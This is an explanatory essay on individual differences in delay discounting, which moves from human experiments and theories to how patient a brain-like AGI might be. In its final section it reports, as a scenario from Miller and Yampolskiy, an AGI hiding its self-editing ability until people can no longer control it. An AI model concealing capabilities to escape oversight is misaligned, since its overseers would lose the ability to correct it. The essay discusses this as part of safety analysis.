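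Exciting the brain's reward system doesn't necessarily make people impatient about money either. *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting* reports that erotic pictures increased activity in reward regions but didn't change discounting, and that discounting didn't change significantly more in people with larger brain responses.

### How large the shifts are and how long they last

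The table compares these effects with the spread between individuals. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and laboratory rats probably vary less than people do.

| Manipulation | Shift in standard deviations | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Amisulpride, same people tested twice | about 0.05 | no clear change |
| Amisulpride, separate groups | about 0.58 | more patient |
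| D1 antagonists, rats | 0.53 | less patient |
| D2 antagonists, rats | 0.51 | less patient |
| Dopamine transporter drugs, rats | 0.34 | more patient |
| Episodic future thinking, adolescents | about 0.28 | more patient |
| Acute stress | 0.18 | no clear change |

A shift of 0.28 would move a person of average patience past about 11% of other people. If log k varies as much as it did among the Italian volunteers, the shift would also cut k almost in half, so a reward would take nearly twice as long to lose half its value. Even so, this change is small compared with the differences between people. Among the Italian men, one at the impatient end (a half-value delay of about 4 days) would have to halve his k almost four times to reach the median (about two months).

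Most of these shifts are also short-lived, or nobody has followed them for long. Experiments on future thinking usually measure discounting while people can still see the reminders, and the 14-day drinking trial kept sending reminders. Training programs aim for more lasting change, but only about a quarter of the training studies in a review of 98 papers found a reduction in discounting (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, as summarized in the Psychonomic Society's *Long shots into the future*). Natural differences between people last much longer. The people whom Strickland and colleagues followed for two years largely kept their rank order.

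## Theories of what differs between patient and impatient people

The effects of drugs and reminders don't explain why one person's k is a hundred times another's. Mazur's formula doesn't either, because it describes people's choices but not what produces them.

At least four theories could explain why some people are more patient than others. Patient people may care more about the future, or they may be more confident that a promised reward will arrive. Their brains may give more weight to learning units with long time horizons. Or they may be better at predicting what a later reward will be worth to them.

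### A preference for sooner rewards

Economists have usually treated impatience as a taste. In their models, each person multiplies future satisfaction by a discount factor, and people differ in that factor as they differ in how much they like sugar. On this view, two people with different values of k would still choose differently if both were certain of being paid and knew exactly how much they would enjoy the money.

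The stability of people's rank order over two years fits this account well. In *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) note that people who discount one kind of reward steeply tend to discount others steeply too, which suggests a general trait. But patience about money predicts patience about other rewards only moderately well, even after correcting for noise in the tests. If a single preference governed every choice, the corrected correlation should be close to 1. The account also doesn't explain why the discount curve is a hyperbola, so one has to assume that people's tastes happen to have that shape.

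The brain may contain something like a built-in discount factor. In temporal-difference learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the learner multiplies the value of its present situation by a discount factor, γ, and subtracts the value of the previous one. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that dopamine neurons respond roughly this way to signals from the nucleus accumbens. The response has a positive part and a larger negative part, and the ratio of the two gives a γ below 1. Animals with different ratios might differ in patience, but testing this would require comparing patient and impatient animals.

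### Doubt about whether the reward will arrive

A reward promised for next year may never come, because the person who promised it may forget or go bankrupt, or the person waiting may die. If the risk of losing the reward is the same every day, at a hazard rate λ, the chance that it is still available after D days is e^(−λD). Someone who multiplies the amount of the reward by that chance will discount exponentially.

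In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the person doesn't know λ. The person has to consider every possible hazard rate and weight each by how likely it is. Suppose these beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones and the weight on each λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The expected chance of receiving the reward is the weighted average of all the exponential curves:

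∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + D)) dλ

= (1/k) × 1/(1/k + D)

= 1/(1 + kD)

This is Mazur's formula, with k as the average hazard rate the person expects. If someone knows that the hazard rate is 0.01 per day, the chance of payment is 37% after 100 days and less than 0.01% after 1,000. If 0.01 is only the average of many possible rates, the chance is 50% after 100 days and 9% after 1,000. The curve flattens because a reward is likely to last 1,000 days only if the hazard rate is low, so low rates dominate the average at long delays.

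A person with these beliefs should also learn from waiting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the rule for a broader family of beliefs that includes Sozou's. In his case, the expected hazard rate falls from k to k/(1 + kt) after t days without a loss, so a rate of 0.01 per day would halve after 100 days. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that other beliefs about the hazard rate produce discount curves other than the hyperbola, and that complete certainty about the rate produces an exponential.

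On this theory, people are impatient because they expect promises to be broken. That would explain why children who had experienced neglect or harsh parenting discounted more steeply.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa, 2007) tested the theory on 31 students in Tokyo. The students made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum immediately and 1,000 yen after a delay of one week to 25 years. They then estimated their chance of receiving the money at each delay. The estimates followed a hyperbola better than an exponential, as Sozou's theory requires. Students whose estimates fell faster also tended to have a higher k, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

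Only 26 students had usable scores on both measures, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The students also gave their estimates after making their choices, and some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons.

The individual results fit the theory less well than the correlation does. If people value a delayed reward at its amount times the chance of getting it, value and estimated chance should fall at the same rate as the delay grows. For 16 of the 26 students, the estimated chance fell faster. On the fitted curves, one student gave a payment due in a year a 16% chance of arriving but still valued the 1,000 yen at about 880. Another gave it a 98% chance and valued it at about 115 yen. Some of this may be because people are bad at putting numbers on their doubts, but doubt can hardly be the main reason for the second student's impatience.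 Takahashi and colleagues likewise concluded that doubt about payment is related to discounting but doesn't fully account for it.

Saito (2015) makes a theoretical objection in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*. Saito proves that if people discount only because the risk of losing a reward grows with delay, and they weigh that risk by its expected value, they never change their minds merely because time has passed.

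For example, someone with a k of 0.01 prefers $75 in 426 days to $55 in 365 days. If both offers still stand on day 365, the hazard rate is probably low, and the $75 has an 88% chance of lasting another 61 days. It is then worth about $66, so the person keeps waiting. Someone with a hyperbolic preference would value it at $47 and take the $55.

Sozou's theory can therefore explain why people asked on a single day answer differently about near and distant payments, but not why they abandon their own plans. Questionnaires only record choices made on one day, so the theory could still explain a measured k. Saito also notes that people could change their minds if they were unsure when the reward would come, not just whether it would.

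### A mixture of learning units

Averaging over parts of the brain instead of over a person's beliefs gives the same integral. Suppose the brain has many units that learn the value of rewards, each unit discounts exponentially at its own rate, and choices follow the average of the units' discounted values. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average discount factor at delay D is again 1/(1 + kD), where k now describes the mix of units.

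*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a program that works this way. Each of its units had its own γ, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the units voted on what to do. The average of γᴰ over that range is 1/(1 + D), a hyperbola with a k of 1 per step. A few dozen units were enough for the program's choices to closely match a hyperbola on a version of Mazur's choice task. To produce a k of 0.01 per day, the units' daily γs would have to cluster near 1, with half of them above 0.993.

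This design has the advantage of keeping learning simple. A program that learns one step at a time needs a reward to lose the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Although a hyperbola doesn't meet this requirement, each unit in the mixture does.

Suppose a person has only two discounting units, where one halves a reward's value for every 10 days of delay and the other for every 1,000 days. If the units have equal weight, $100 in 100 days is worth about $47 now. If the faster-discounting unit has 80% of the weight, the same $100 is worth about $19. An impatient person might therefore have the same kinds of units as a patient one but weight them differently.

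There is now good evidence that such units exist in rodents. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found that they had a range of discount factors. An exponential curve fitted individual neurons' discounting better than a hyperbola did, and a neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar spread in dopamine signals between brain regions in rats, with the longest time horizons in the ventral striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum.

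The mouse study is only indirect evidence about why people differ in patience. The mice waited less than ten seconds for water, and a neuron's discount factor didn't correlate with the mouse's anticipatory licking, the study's behavioral measure of discounting. The theory still needs evidence that patient and impatient people have different mixes of discount factors, and that the same neurons deal with payments due in six months.

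### Noisy forecasts of the future

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, argue that much apparent impatience comes from bad forecasts, as when a driver hits a pothole hard because it looked small from a distance. The person in their model is perfectly patient and gives a reward in ten years the same weight as one today, but can't tell exactly how good the later reward will be.

The person imagines the future reward and gets an estimate of its value that is right on average but noisy. The further away the reward is, the noisier the estimate. A sensible person doesn't fully trust a noisy estimate and moves it towards the average value of things of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the person will on average count only a fraction of the reward's true value:

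D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

D(t) is the fraction, not a delay, and α is the variance of the noise added per unit of time, divided by the variance in the true value of such rewards.

Suppose that the enjoyment of outings has a variance of 100 points, and that each month of delay adds 10 points to the variance of the noise in a person's forecast. Then α is 10/100, or 0.1 per month. For an outing ten months away, the noise has a variance of 100, the same as the outings themselves, so the person gives the forecast half weight. An outing that will be worth 30 points counts as 15 on average. If it is 30 months away, it counts as 7.5.

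Someone who imagined the outing four times independently and averaged the results would cut the noise variance to a quarter. With an α of 0.025, the same outing would count as 24 points at ten months and 17 at 30 months. This person would look more patient without caring more about the future. Gabaix and Laibson also show that a researcher who fitted a standard discounting model to such choices would recover D(t) as if it were a true preference.

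The model correctly predicts several experimental results that a fixed preference would not predict. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which people divided a task between now and later, and those who had an hour to think beforehand chose more patiently. In other studies, people who had to keep something else in mind while choosing became less patient. In an abstract computer task, monkeys acted as if rewards lost 10% of their value per second, but they hardly discounted in a foraging task with the same timing. Episodic future thinking, which makes later events easier to picture, also reduces discounting. If people think harder when more is at stake, the model also explains why they discount large sums less steeply.

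Some of the other evidence for the model is weaker than it looks. People in the model never pay to restrict their future choices, because they have no self-control problem, and experiments have found little willingness to pay for this. But people with a hyperbolic preference who didn't foresee their changes of mind wouldn't pay either. Gabaix and Laibson also cite the 1994 finding that older people discount less steeply, which they attribute to experience, but later meta-analyses found almost no age difference. The model also predicts that cognitive decline makes people less patient, so it could fit almost any pattern in old age.

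The assumption that the average value is zero matters a good deal. If the average were 1, a reward really worth 3 would lose value with delay, but one worth ½ would gain value, because the person would move the estimate up towards 1. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the average will often be near zero because bad events are about as common as good ones, and because even a pleasant event uses up time that could go to something else. That is plausible for outings or job offers, but less so for money, which is nearly always welcome. A discounting questionnaire also states both sums exactly, so people only have to forecast how useful the money will be.

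### The link with intelligence

If better forecasters discount less steeply, intelligent people should be more patient, and they tend to be. Gabaix and Laibson cite four studies in which people with higher IQ scores had lower discount rates, and intelligence and patience also overlap genetically.

This link between intelligence and patience supports the forecasting model, but the other theories can explain it too. Intelligent people tend to earn more, so they may need the money less today and have had fewer promises broken. Patient people may stay in school longer, which could raise their test scores. Intelligence may also affect how people answer the discounting questions. Someone who can work out that getting $75 in 61 days instead of $55 today is an excellent rate of interest has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on picturing the future. People who find the questions confusing may answer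 partly at random, which can look like impatience if most of the choices favor waiting.

The size of the differences between people is a bigger problem for the forecasting model. If forecasting noise alone caused the hundredfold range of k among healthy adults, the variance of that noise would also have to differ a hundredfold, so the most impatient people would make errors ten times as large as the most patient. They would have to imagine the future a hundred times as often to close the gap. People surely differ in how well they foresee their own needs, but probably not by that much, so other causes must contribute. Gabaix and Laibson accept that true time preferences may exist alongside the effect they describe.

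Impatience over short waits is also hard to explain as bad forecasting. The Brazilian schoolchildren described earlier usually took one point towards candy almost at once instead of waiting 20 seconds for two. They had very little to forecast, particularly after several rounds of the same choice. A dislike of waiting explains their choices better. The near-zero correlation between their choices and their IQ does fit the forecasting model, though, which predicts that intelligence matters less when the future is easy to foresee.

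### Telling the theories apart

The most useful evidence comes from changing one possible cause while leaving the others alone. Extra time to think doesn't make a payment more likely to arrive, and there is no obvious reason it would change a basic taste, so its effect favors the forecasting model. The correlation between k and the estimated chance of payment favors Sozou's theory, although the Tokyo study was small and many students' answers didn't match the theory's prediction. The recordings from dopamine neurons are direct evidence for a mixture of units, but only in rodents and over seconds. The case for a pure preference is based mostly on behavior the other theories don't explain, such as that of the student who was almost sure of being paid and still wouldn't wait. A person's k therefore probably has several causes, and two people with the same k may be impatient for different reasons.

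Some of the theories are also compatible. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* relates Sozou's argument about hazard rates to the discount factors used in reinforcement learning. A brain could use a mixture of units to handle uncertainty about the hazard rate. Sozou's theory would then explain why people discount as they do, and the mixture would explain how.

The shape of the discounting curve barely helps us choose between the theories, because many mechanisms produce a hyperbola. Story and colleagues derive a hyperbola in two more ways. Someone who can invest money at simple interest of k per day should value $100 in D days at 100/(1 + kD) dollars now. An animal that tries to maximize its food per minute will also discount hyperbolically if even an "immediate" reward takes a moment to collect. Takahashi and colleagues add that people would produce a similar curve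 if they discounted exponentially but felt long delays as shorter than they are.

Delay discounting is stable, heritable and steeper in people with addictions than in controls, but these findings don't distinguish between the theories either. Each of the four proposed causes could last for years, be heritable, and make a drug today more attractive than good health later.

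## What the variation implies for the patience of a brain-like AGI

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so human discount rates are only weak evidence of how patient one would be. They are stronger evidence if its designers copy the parts of the brain that make people patient or impatient. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes what a brain-like AGI might look like in a series of posts that begins with *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*

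### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out much like an untrained neural network and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate drives and sends the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. On this view, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning subsystems, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things than ours do.

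The steering subsystem has no concept of a pension or a deadline. Byrnes therefore proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from whatever the animal is thinking. One of them predicts valence, roughly how good or bad the current thought is overall. The brain keeps thoughts with high valence, which can lead to action, and replaces those with low valence.

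Some biological evidence supports this division. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the innate machinery. But the Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, says the theory's details are not fully worked out. Byrnes also expects AGI to have this kind of design, and many AI researchers disagree. If large language models are enough to reach AGI, human discount rates matter much less.

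### How patience arises in the model

Byrnes thinks the brain probably has "an adjustable parameter" for time-discounting, although it may not work as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. His model omits this parameter for simplicity but can still produce patient behavior. For example, someone who feels cold and decides to fetch a sweater gets no warmth while climbing the stairs, but their brain has learned that such plans end in warmth, so the plan has a high valence all the way up.

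In textbook reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting only the next ground-truth reward, meaning the steering subsystem's next reaction to something that has actually happened. One of his reasons is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This is suggestive at best, since a sum could give the same result with a more complicated reward function, as he acknowledges.

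Byrnes argues that a brain can act patiently even if it predicts only the next reward. In his example, a person could eat a tasty jelly bean now, but a monster would then bite off their arm tomorrow. The person refuses the jelly bean because the thought of eating it includes the thought of the monster, which makes the whole plan unattractive immediately. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he makes a similar point about cocaine. Whether someone takes it depends on whether the thought of taking it is appealing at that moment, which isn't the same as whether it will lead to more reward later.

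If a brain discounted in steps of 0.3 seconds, there would be 288,000 steps in a day, and the discount factor γ would have to be about 0.9999976 per step for a reward to keep half its value until tomorrow. Byrnes's model avoids this practical problem because a single idea, such as "I'm getting lunch", can stay active from the bus ride to the first bite, so the brain doesn't have to pass value back through thousands of steps.

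The jelly bean example explains how people can be patient at all, but not why one person waits 61 days for $75 and another takes $55 today, since both can think about the later payment. Their discounting parameters might differ, or one might imagine the later payment more vividly, which would fit the effect of episodic future thinking. Their innate drives might also differ. Byrnes argues that people's innate reward functions differ and that these differences are heritable. Someone who finds it rewarding to feel prudent has an extra reason to wait, whatever their discounting parameter.

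### How much a small change alters the value of a reward

If a brain-like AGI has a discounting parameter, the effect of a small change in it depends on the shape of the AGI's discounting curve. The calculations from here on go beyond what Byrnes has proposed, and those in this part are plain algebra.

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the delay at which a reward loses half its value about ten times as long, and so does cutting k from 0.01 to 0.001 on Mazur's hyperbola. But the change in γ multiplies the value of a reward 1,000 steps away by about 8,500, while the change in k multiplies it by only 5.5.

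| Delay | Rise in value when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999 | Rise in value when k goes from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 8,500-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10³⁹-fold | 9.2-fold |

The last column can never reach tenfold. If k falls to a tenth of its old value, the reward's value rises by a factor of

(1 + kD)/(1 + kD/10)

At very long delays the 1s hardly matter, so the ratio approaches 10. A very small percentage cut in k raises the value of a reward by about kD/(1 + kD) times that percentage. This fraction is always below 1, so a 1% cut in k raises the value by at most about 1%.

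Exponential discounting has no such limit. Writing γ as e^(−r), where r is the discount rate per step, gives a reward D steps away a value of e^(−rD). The percentage rise in value is then rD times the percentage cut in r, so it keeps growing with delay. At γ = 0.99, a 1% cut in r raises the value of a reward 1,000 steps away by about 11%, and multiplies the value of one 10,000 steps away by 2.7.

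An AGI with a single γ would therefore be far more sensitive to small errors in its discount parameter than one with human-like hyperbolic discounting, at least in how it values distant rewards. But many of these enormous ratios compare one negligible value with another. A reward of 100 that is 10,000 steps away is worth practically nothing at γ = 0.99, and less than 0.01 even at γ = 0.999.

### When a change in value changes a choice

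Suppose an agent that discounts hyperbolically can have 60 now or 100 in 30 days. It is indifferent when 60 = 100/(1 + 30k), which gives a k of about 0.022. At a k of 0.021, the later reward is worth about 61 now, so the agent waits. At 0.023, it is worth about 59, so the agent takes the 60. A 10% change in k can therefore reverse the choice when k is close to 0.022, but a tenfold increase from 0.001 to 0.01 doesn't change it, because the later reward is still worth about 77.

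A small change in k would rarely alter any one choice. The average k of Garofalo and colleagues' Italian volunteers was also about 0.022, so this offer would split the group roughly in half. But if every volunteer's k rose by 10%, fewer than 2% of them would change their answer.

Longer sequences of choices have thresholds too. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe a classic result about agents that maximize their expected discounted reward in a world with finitely many situations and actions. The possible values of γ divide into a finite number of ranges, and the same policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) is best across each range. A small change in γ therefore changes the best policy only if it crosses a boundary. The proof of this result doesn't carry over to agents that also care about risk, because their best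 policy can change from one step to the next.

Above the last boundary, making the agent more patient no longer changes what it should do. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduces the term "Blackwell discount factor" for this boundary. It also shows that a policy can be best at one γ, stop being best at a higher one, and become best again at a still higher one. Raising γ therefore doesn't always move behavior in one direction.

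Engineers already use such a threshold in language models. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve math problems and reduced the reward for a correct answer slightly for each extra token (a word or part of one) of reasoning. The models gave much shorter answers and were about as accurate as models trained without discounting. Too much discounting would make them less accurate. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a model can answer in two steps with a 90% chance of being right, or in three steps with certainty. With a discount factor of γ, the quick answer is worth 0.9γ and the careful one γ², so the careful answer is worth more only if γ is above 0.9.

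Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of problems and policies, some γ below 1 is high enough to avoid this loss of accuracy on all of them. An AGI would keep meeting new problems, so its designers couldn't check in advance that their γ was high enough.

Some choices vary smoothly with γ and can be much less sensitive to it than the value of a distant reward is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that can collect a reward once, at any step. The reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and on towards 1. By their formula, the best time to collect is after about 8 steps at γ = 0.99 and after 30 steps at γ = 0.999. The more patient agent waits almost four times as long and gets a reward of 0.97 instead of 0.90, whereas the same change in γ raises the value of a reward 1,000 steps away 8,500-fold.

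### What the human spread can and can't tell us

Healthy people's discount rates differ more than a hundredfold, even though their brains are very similar. This doesn't imply that patience is very sensitive to small differences in the brain.

Suppose k depends on several settings of the brain that vary independently between people. If v₁ is the variance of one setting and s₁ is its sensitivity, meaning how much ln k changes when that setting changes by one unit, then for fairly small differences

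variance of ln k ≈ s₁²v₁ + s₂²v₂ + s₃²v₃ + …

Discounting tests measure only the total on the left. Many combinations of sensitivity and variance on the right would produce the same total.

Among the Italian volunteers, the variance of ln k was about 5.2. If the test's reliability was 0.7, about 3.6 of this reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. If each relevant setting has a standard deviation of about 20% between people, a single setting could account for all 3.6 only if a 1% change in it changed k by about 9.5%. A hundred such settings could together account for it if a 1% change in each changed k by a little under 1%. A single setting with that smaller effect could also account for it if, instead of varying by about 20%, people typically differed from the average in that setting by a factor of about seven.

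The human spread fits both cases, but they have very different implications for an AGI. If one setting had a sensitivity of 9.5, a 5% error in copying it would make k about 60% higher. With a hundred less sensitive settings, the same error in one of them would change k by about 5%.

Some of the variation among people also comes from income and experience rather than from how the brain is built. If only the heritable part reflected innate settings, the pooled twin estimate of 38% would leave a variance of about 2 to explain, and the single setting would need a sensitivity of 7 instead of 9.5. Even 7 may be too high, since genes can also affect patience indirectly.

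Drug experiments give more direct evidence, because they change something in the brain and measure the effect on k. In the experiment that tested the same people twice, the dopamine antagonist amisulpride changed k by only about 13%. This is weak evidence against the idea that small differences in dopamine signalling produce most of the variation in k between people. Another amisulpride experiment found a much larger effect, and the brain may compensate for a single dose. If patience peaks at an intermediate level of dopamine, the drug would also have little effect on people near that peak, even if it strongly affected people further from it.

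Genome studies provide only limited evidence about how many settings control patience. The strongest variant that Thorpe and colleagues found accounts for about 0.045% of the variation, which corresponds to a typical difference in k of only about 5% if k varies as much as it did among the Italians. No common variant seems to have a large effect on patience. But we can't infer the number of settings from the number of genes involved, because thousands of variants could act through one sensitive setting, for instance if each slightly changed the amount of dopamine that some group of neurons releases.

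### How the answer depends on the theory of k

The implications for an AGI also depend on what k is. If k is a basic preference, it is itself one of the settings, and designers could in principle choose it. The human spread would show how widely patience can vary in a working brain, and the threshold calculations above would show when a small error matters.

If k is the risk per day that a reward will be lost, as in Sozou's theory, differences in k between people may mostly reflect their experiences. An AGI with backups and reliable partners might then be very patient even if its learning algorithms were the same as a person's. Its starting value of k would also matter less over time, because in Sozou's theory the half-value delay grows by one day for every day without a loss. Two AGIs that began with half-value delays of 10 and 100 days would have delays of 1,010 and 1,100 days after 1,000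 such days, so a tenfold difference would shrink to about 9%.

A mixture of learning units would protect an AGI against some errors in γ. Suppose units with a γ of 0.99 have 90% of the weight and units with a γ of 0.9999 have the rest. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 9% of its value, nearly all of it from the slower-discounting units. Raising the γ of the faster-discounting units to 0.999 increases this to 42%, less than a fivefold rise. In a system with only the faster-discounting units, the same change would increase the reward's value 8,500-fold, as the table shows.

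The forecasting theory gives the most optimistic prediction about patience. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, k is proportional to the variance of forecasting errors, so an AGI whose errors were a third as large as a person's would have a ninth of the person's k. An AGI with full information about the future would not discount at all. Because experience improves forecasts, an AGI could also be patient about subjects it knew well and impatient about unfamiliar ones.

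Byrnes's jelly bean example fits this last theory best, because the person's patience comes from foreseeing what will happen tomorrow. He has also tentatively suggested that evolution may have made people discount less than other animals because human plans are unusually likely to work out. Designers might have the same reason to give a capable AGI a lower discount rate than a person's. Human k would then be a poor guide to the AGI's patience, even if the AGI had a similar parameter.

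### Where people are a poor guide

Engineers can choose settings that no human brain has. They could set γ to 1, so that the AGI didn't discount at all, or make it discount so steeply that it ignored tomorrow. The variance formula describes small differences around the human average and may not apply at all to settings that far from it. Human brains have also been through millions of years of selection against combinations of settings that work badly, and a new design wouldn't have been through that selection.

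Copying an AGI also matters, because identical copies would all respond to a change in k in the same way. If 1,000 people like the Italian volunteers could choose between 60 now and 100 in 30 days, a 10% rise in everyone's k would change about 17 answers. If 1,000 identical copies of an AGI faced the same choice, the same rise would change either all of their answers or none. If their shared k were drawn at random from the human range, there would be about a 98% chance that no answers changed and about a 2% chance that all 1,000 did.

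It's also unclear whether an AGI would discount by calendar time or by subjective time. Suppose it thought 100 times as fast as a person and discounted by subjective time. A k of 0.01 per subjective day would then be 1 per calendar day, and a reward delayed by one calendar day would lose half its value. Lukinova and colleagues found a 10,000-fold gap between people's discount rates for seconds and for days, which gives some reason to doubt that k would stay fixed per subjective day.

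### An AGI that changes its own discounting

An AGI might not keep the discount function it starts with. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that an agent with hyperbolic preferences knows it will later abandon some of its plans. In their example, an agent with a discount rate (k) of 1 per day can have a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these rewards at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the smaller reward.

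Miller and Yampolskiy say that if an AGI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be inconsistent in this way, because most discount functions are. This argument is weak because we can infer little about which functions training will produce from how many are possible, and most reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting, which is consistent. They also argue that an AGI could inherit inconsistency if its preferences came from human ones. That is more relevant to a brain-like AGI, provided that people's hyperbolic choices reflect real preferences and not, say, poor forecasts.

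Inconsistency can make an agent lose a lot of reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of the growing reward, an agent that counts only the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step for a slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. They add that such failures seem rare in practice among game-playing programs, and prove that a nearly consistent discount function can cause only a small loss.

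An AGI that could edit its preferences might fix the problem by keeping the discount weights it had on the day of the edit. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would change its discount function from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay and m is the number of days since the edit. If it made the edit on Monday, the two rewards would still be worth 8 and 10 on Tuesday, and it would wait as planned.

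This edit would also make the AGI more patient over time, which Miller and Yampolskiy don't discuss. Dividing the new function by its value at t = 0 gives 1/(1 + t/(1 + m)), which is Mazur's formula with a k of 1/(1 + m). The half-value delay is one day at the time of the edit, and 100 days later it is 101 days. It grows by a day every day, as in Sozou's theory, so differences in the starting k would fade here too.

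Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not make the edit, at least at first. Its designers might have blocked changes to its preferences, or it might dislike changing them. It might constrain its future choices in another way, such as by giving its future self fewer resources. It might also hide its ability to edit itself until people could no longer control it, or judge that it would lose too much from even a brief delay. Finally, relativity means that there is no single measure of elapsed time for it to use. The possible block by designers seems to matter most for how sensitive the AGI's patience is to the starting value of k, because a safeguard against changing goals would also preserve any mistake in that value.

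If the AGI's impatience came only from poor forecasts, it would have no reason to make the edit. Gabaix and Laibson's agents change their minds because they learn more as a reward gets closer, and locking in an earlier plan would mean ignoring better information.

The edit could also make identical copies differ. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine a copy that travels to another star system at high speed and returns having experienced less time than the original, so the two weigh present and future differently. Switching a copy off could have the same effect if it measured time by its own running hours. Suppose both copies had a half-value delay of 100 days when they made the edit. After 1,000 more days, a copy that ran the whole time would have a half-value delay of 1,100 days, while one that was switched off for 900 of those days would have a delay of 200 days.
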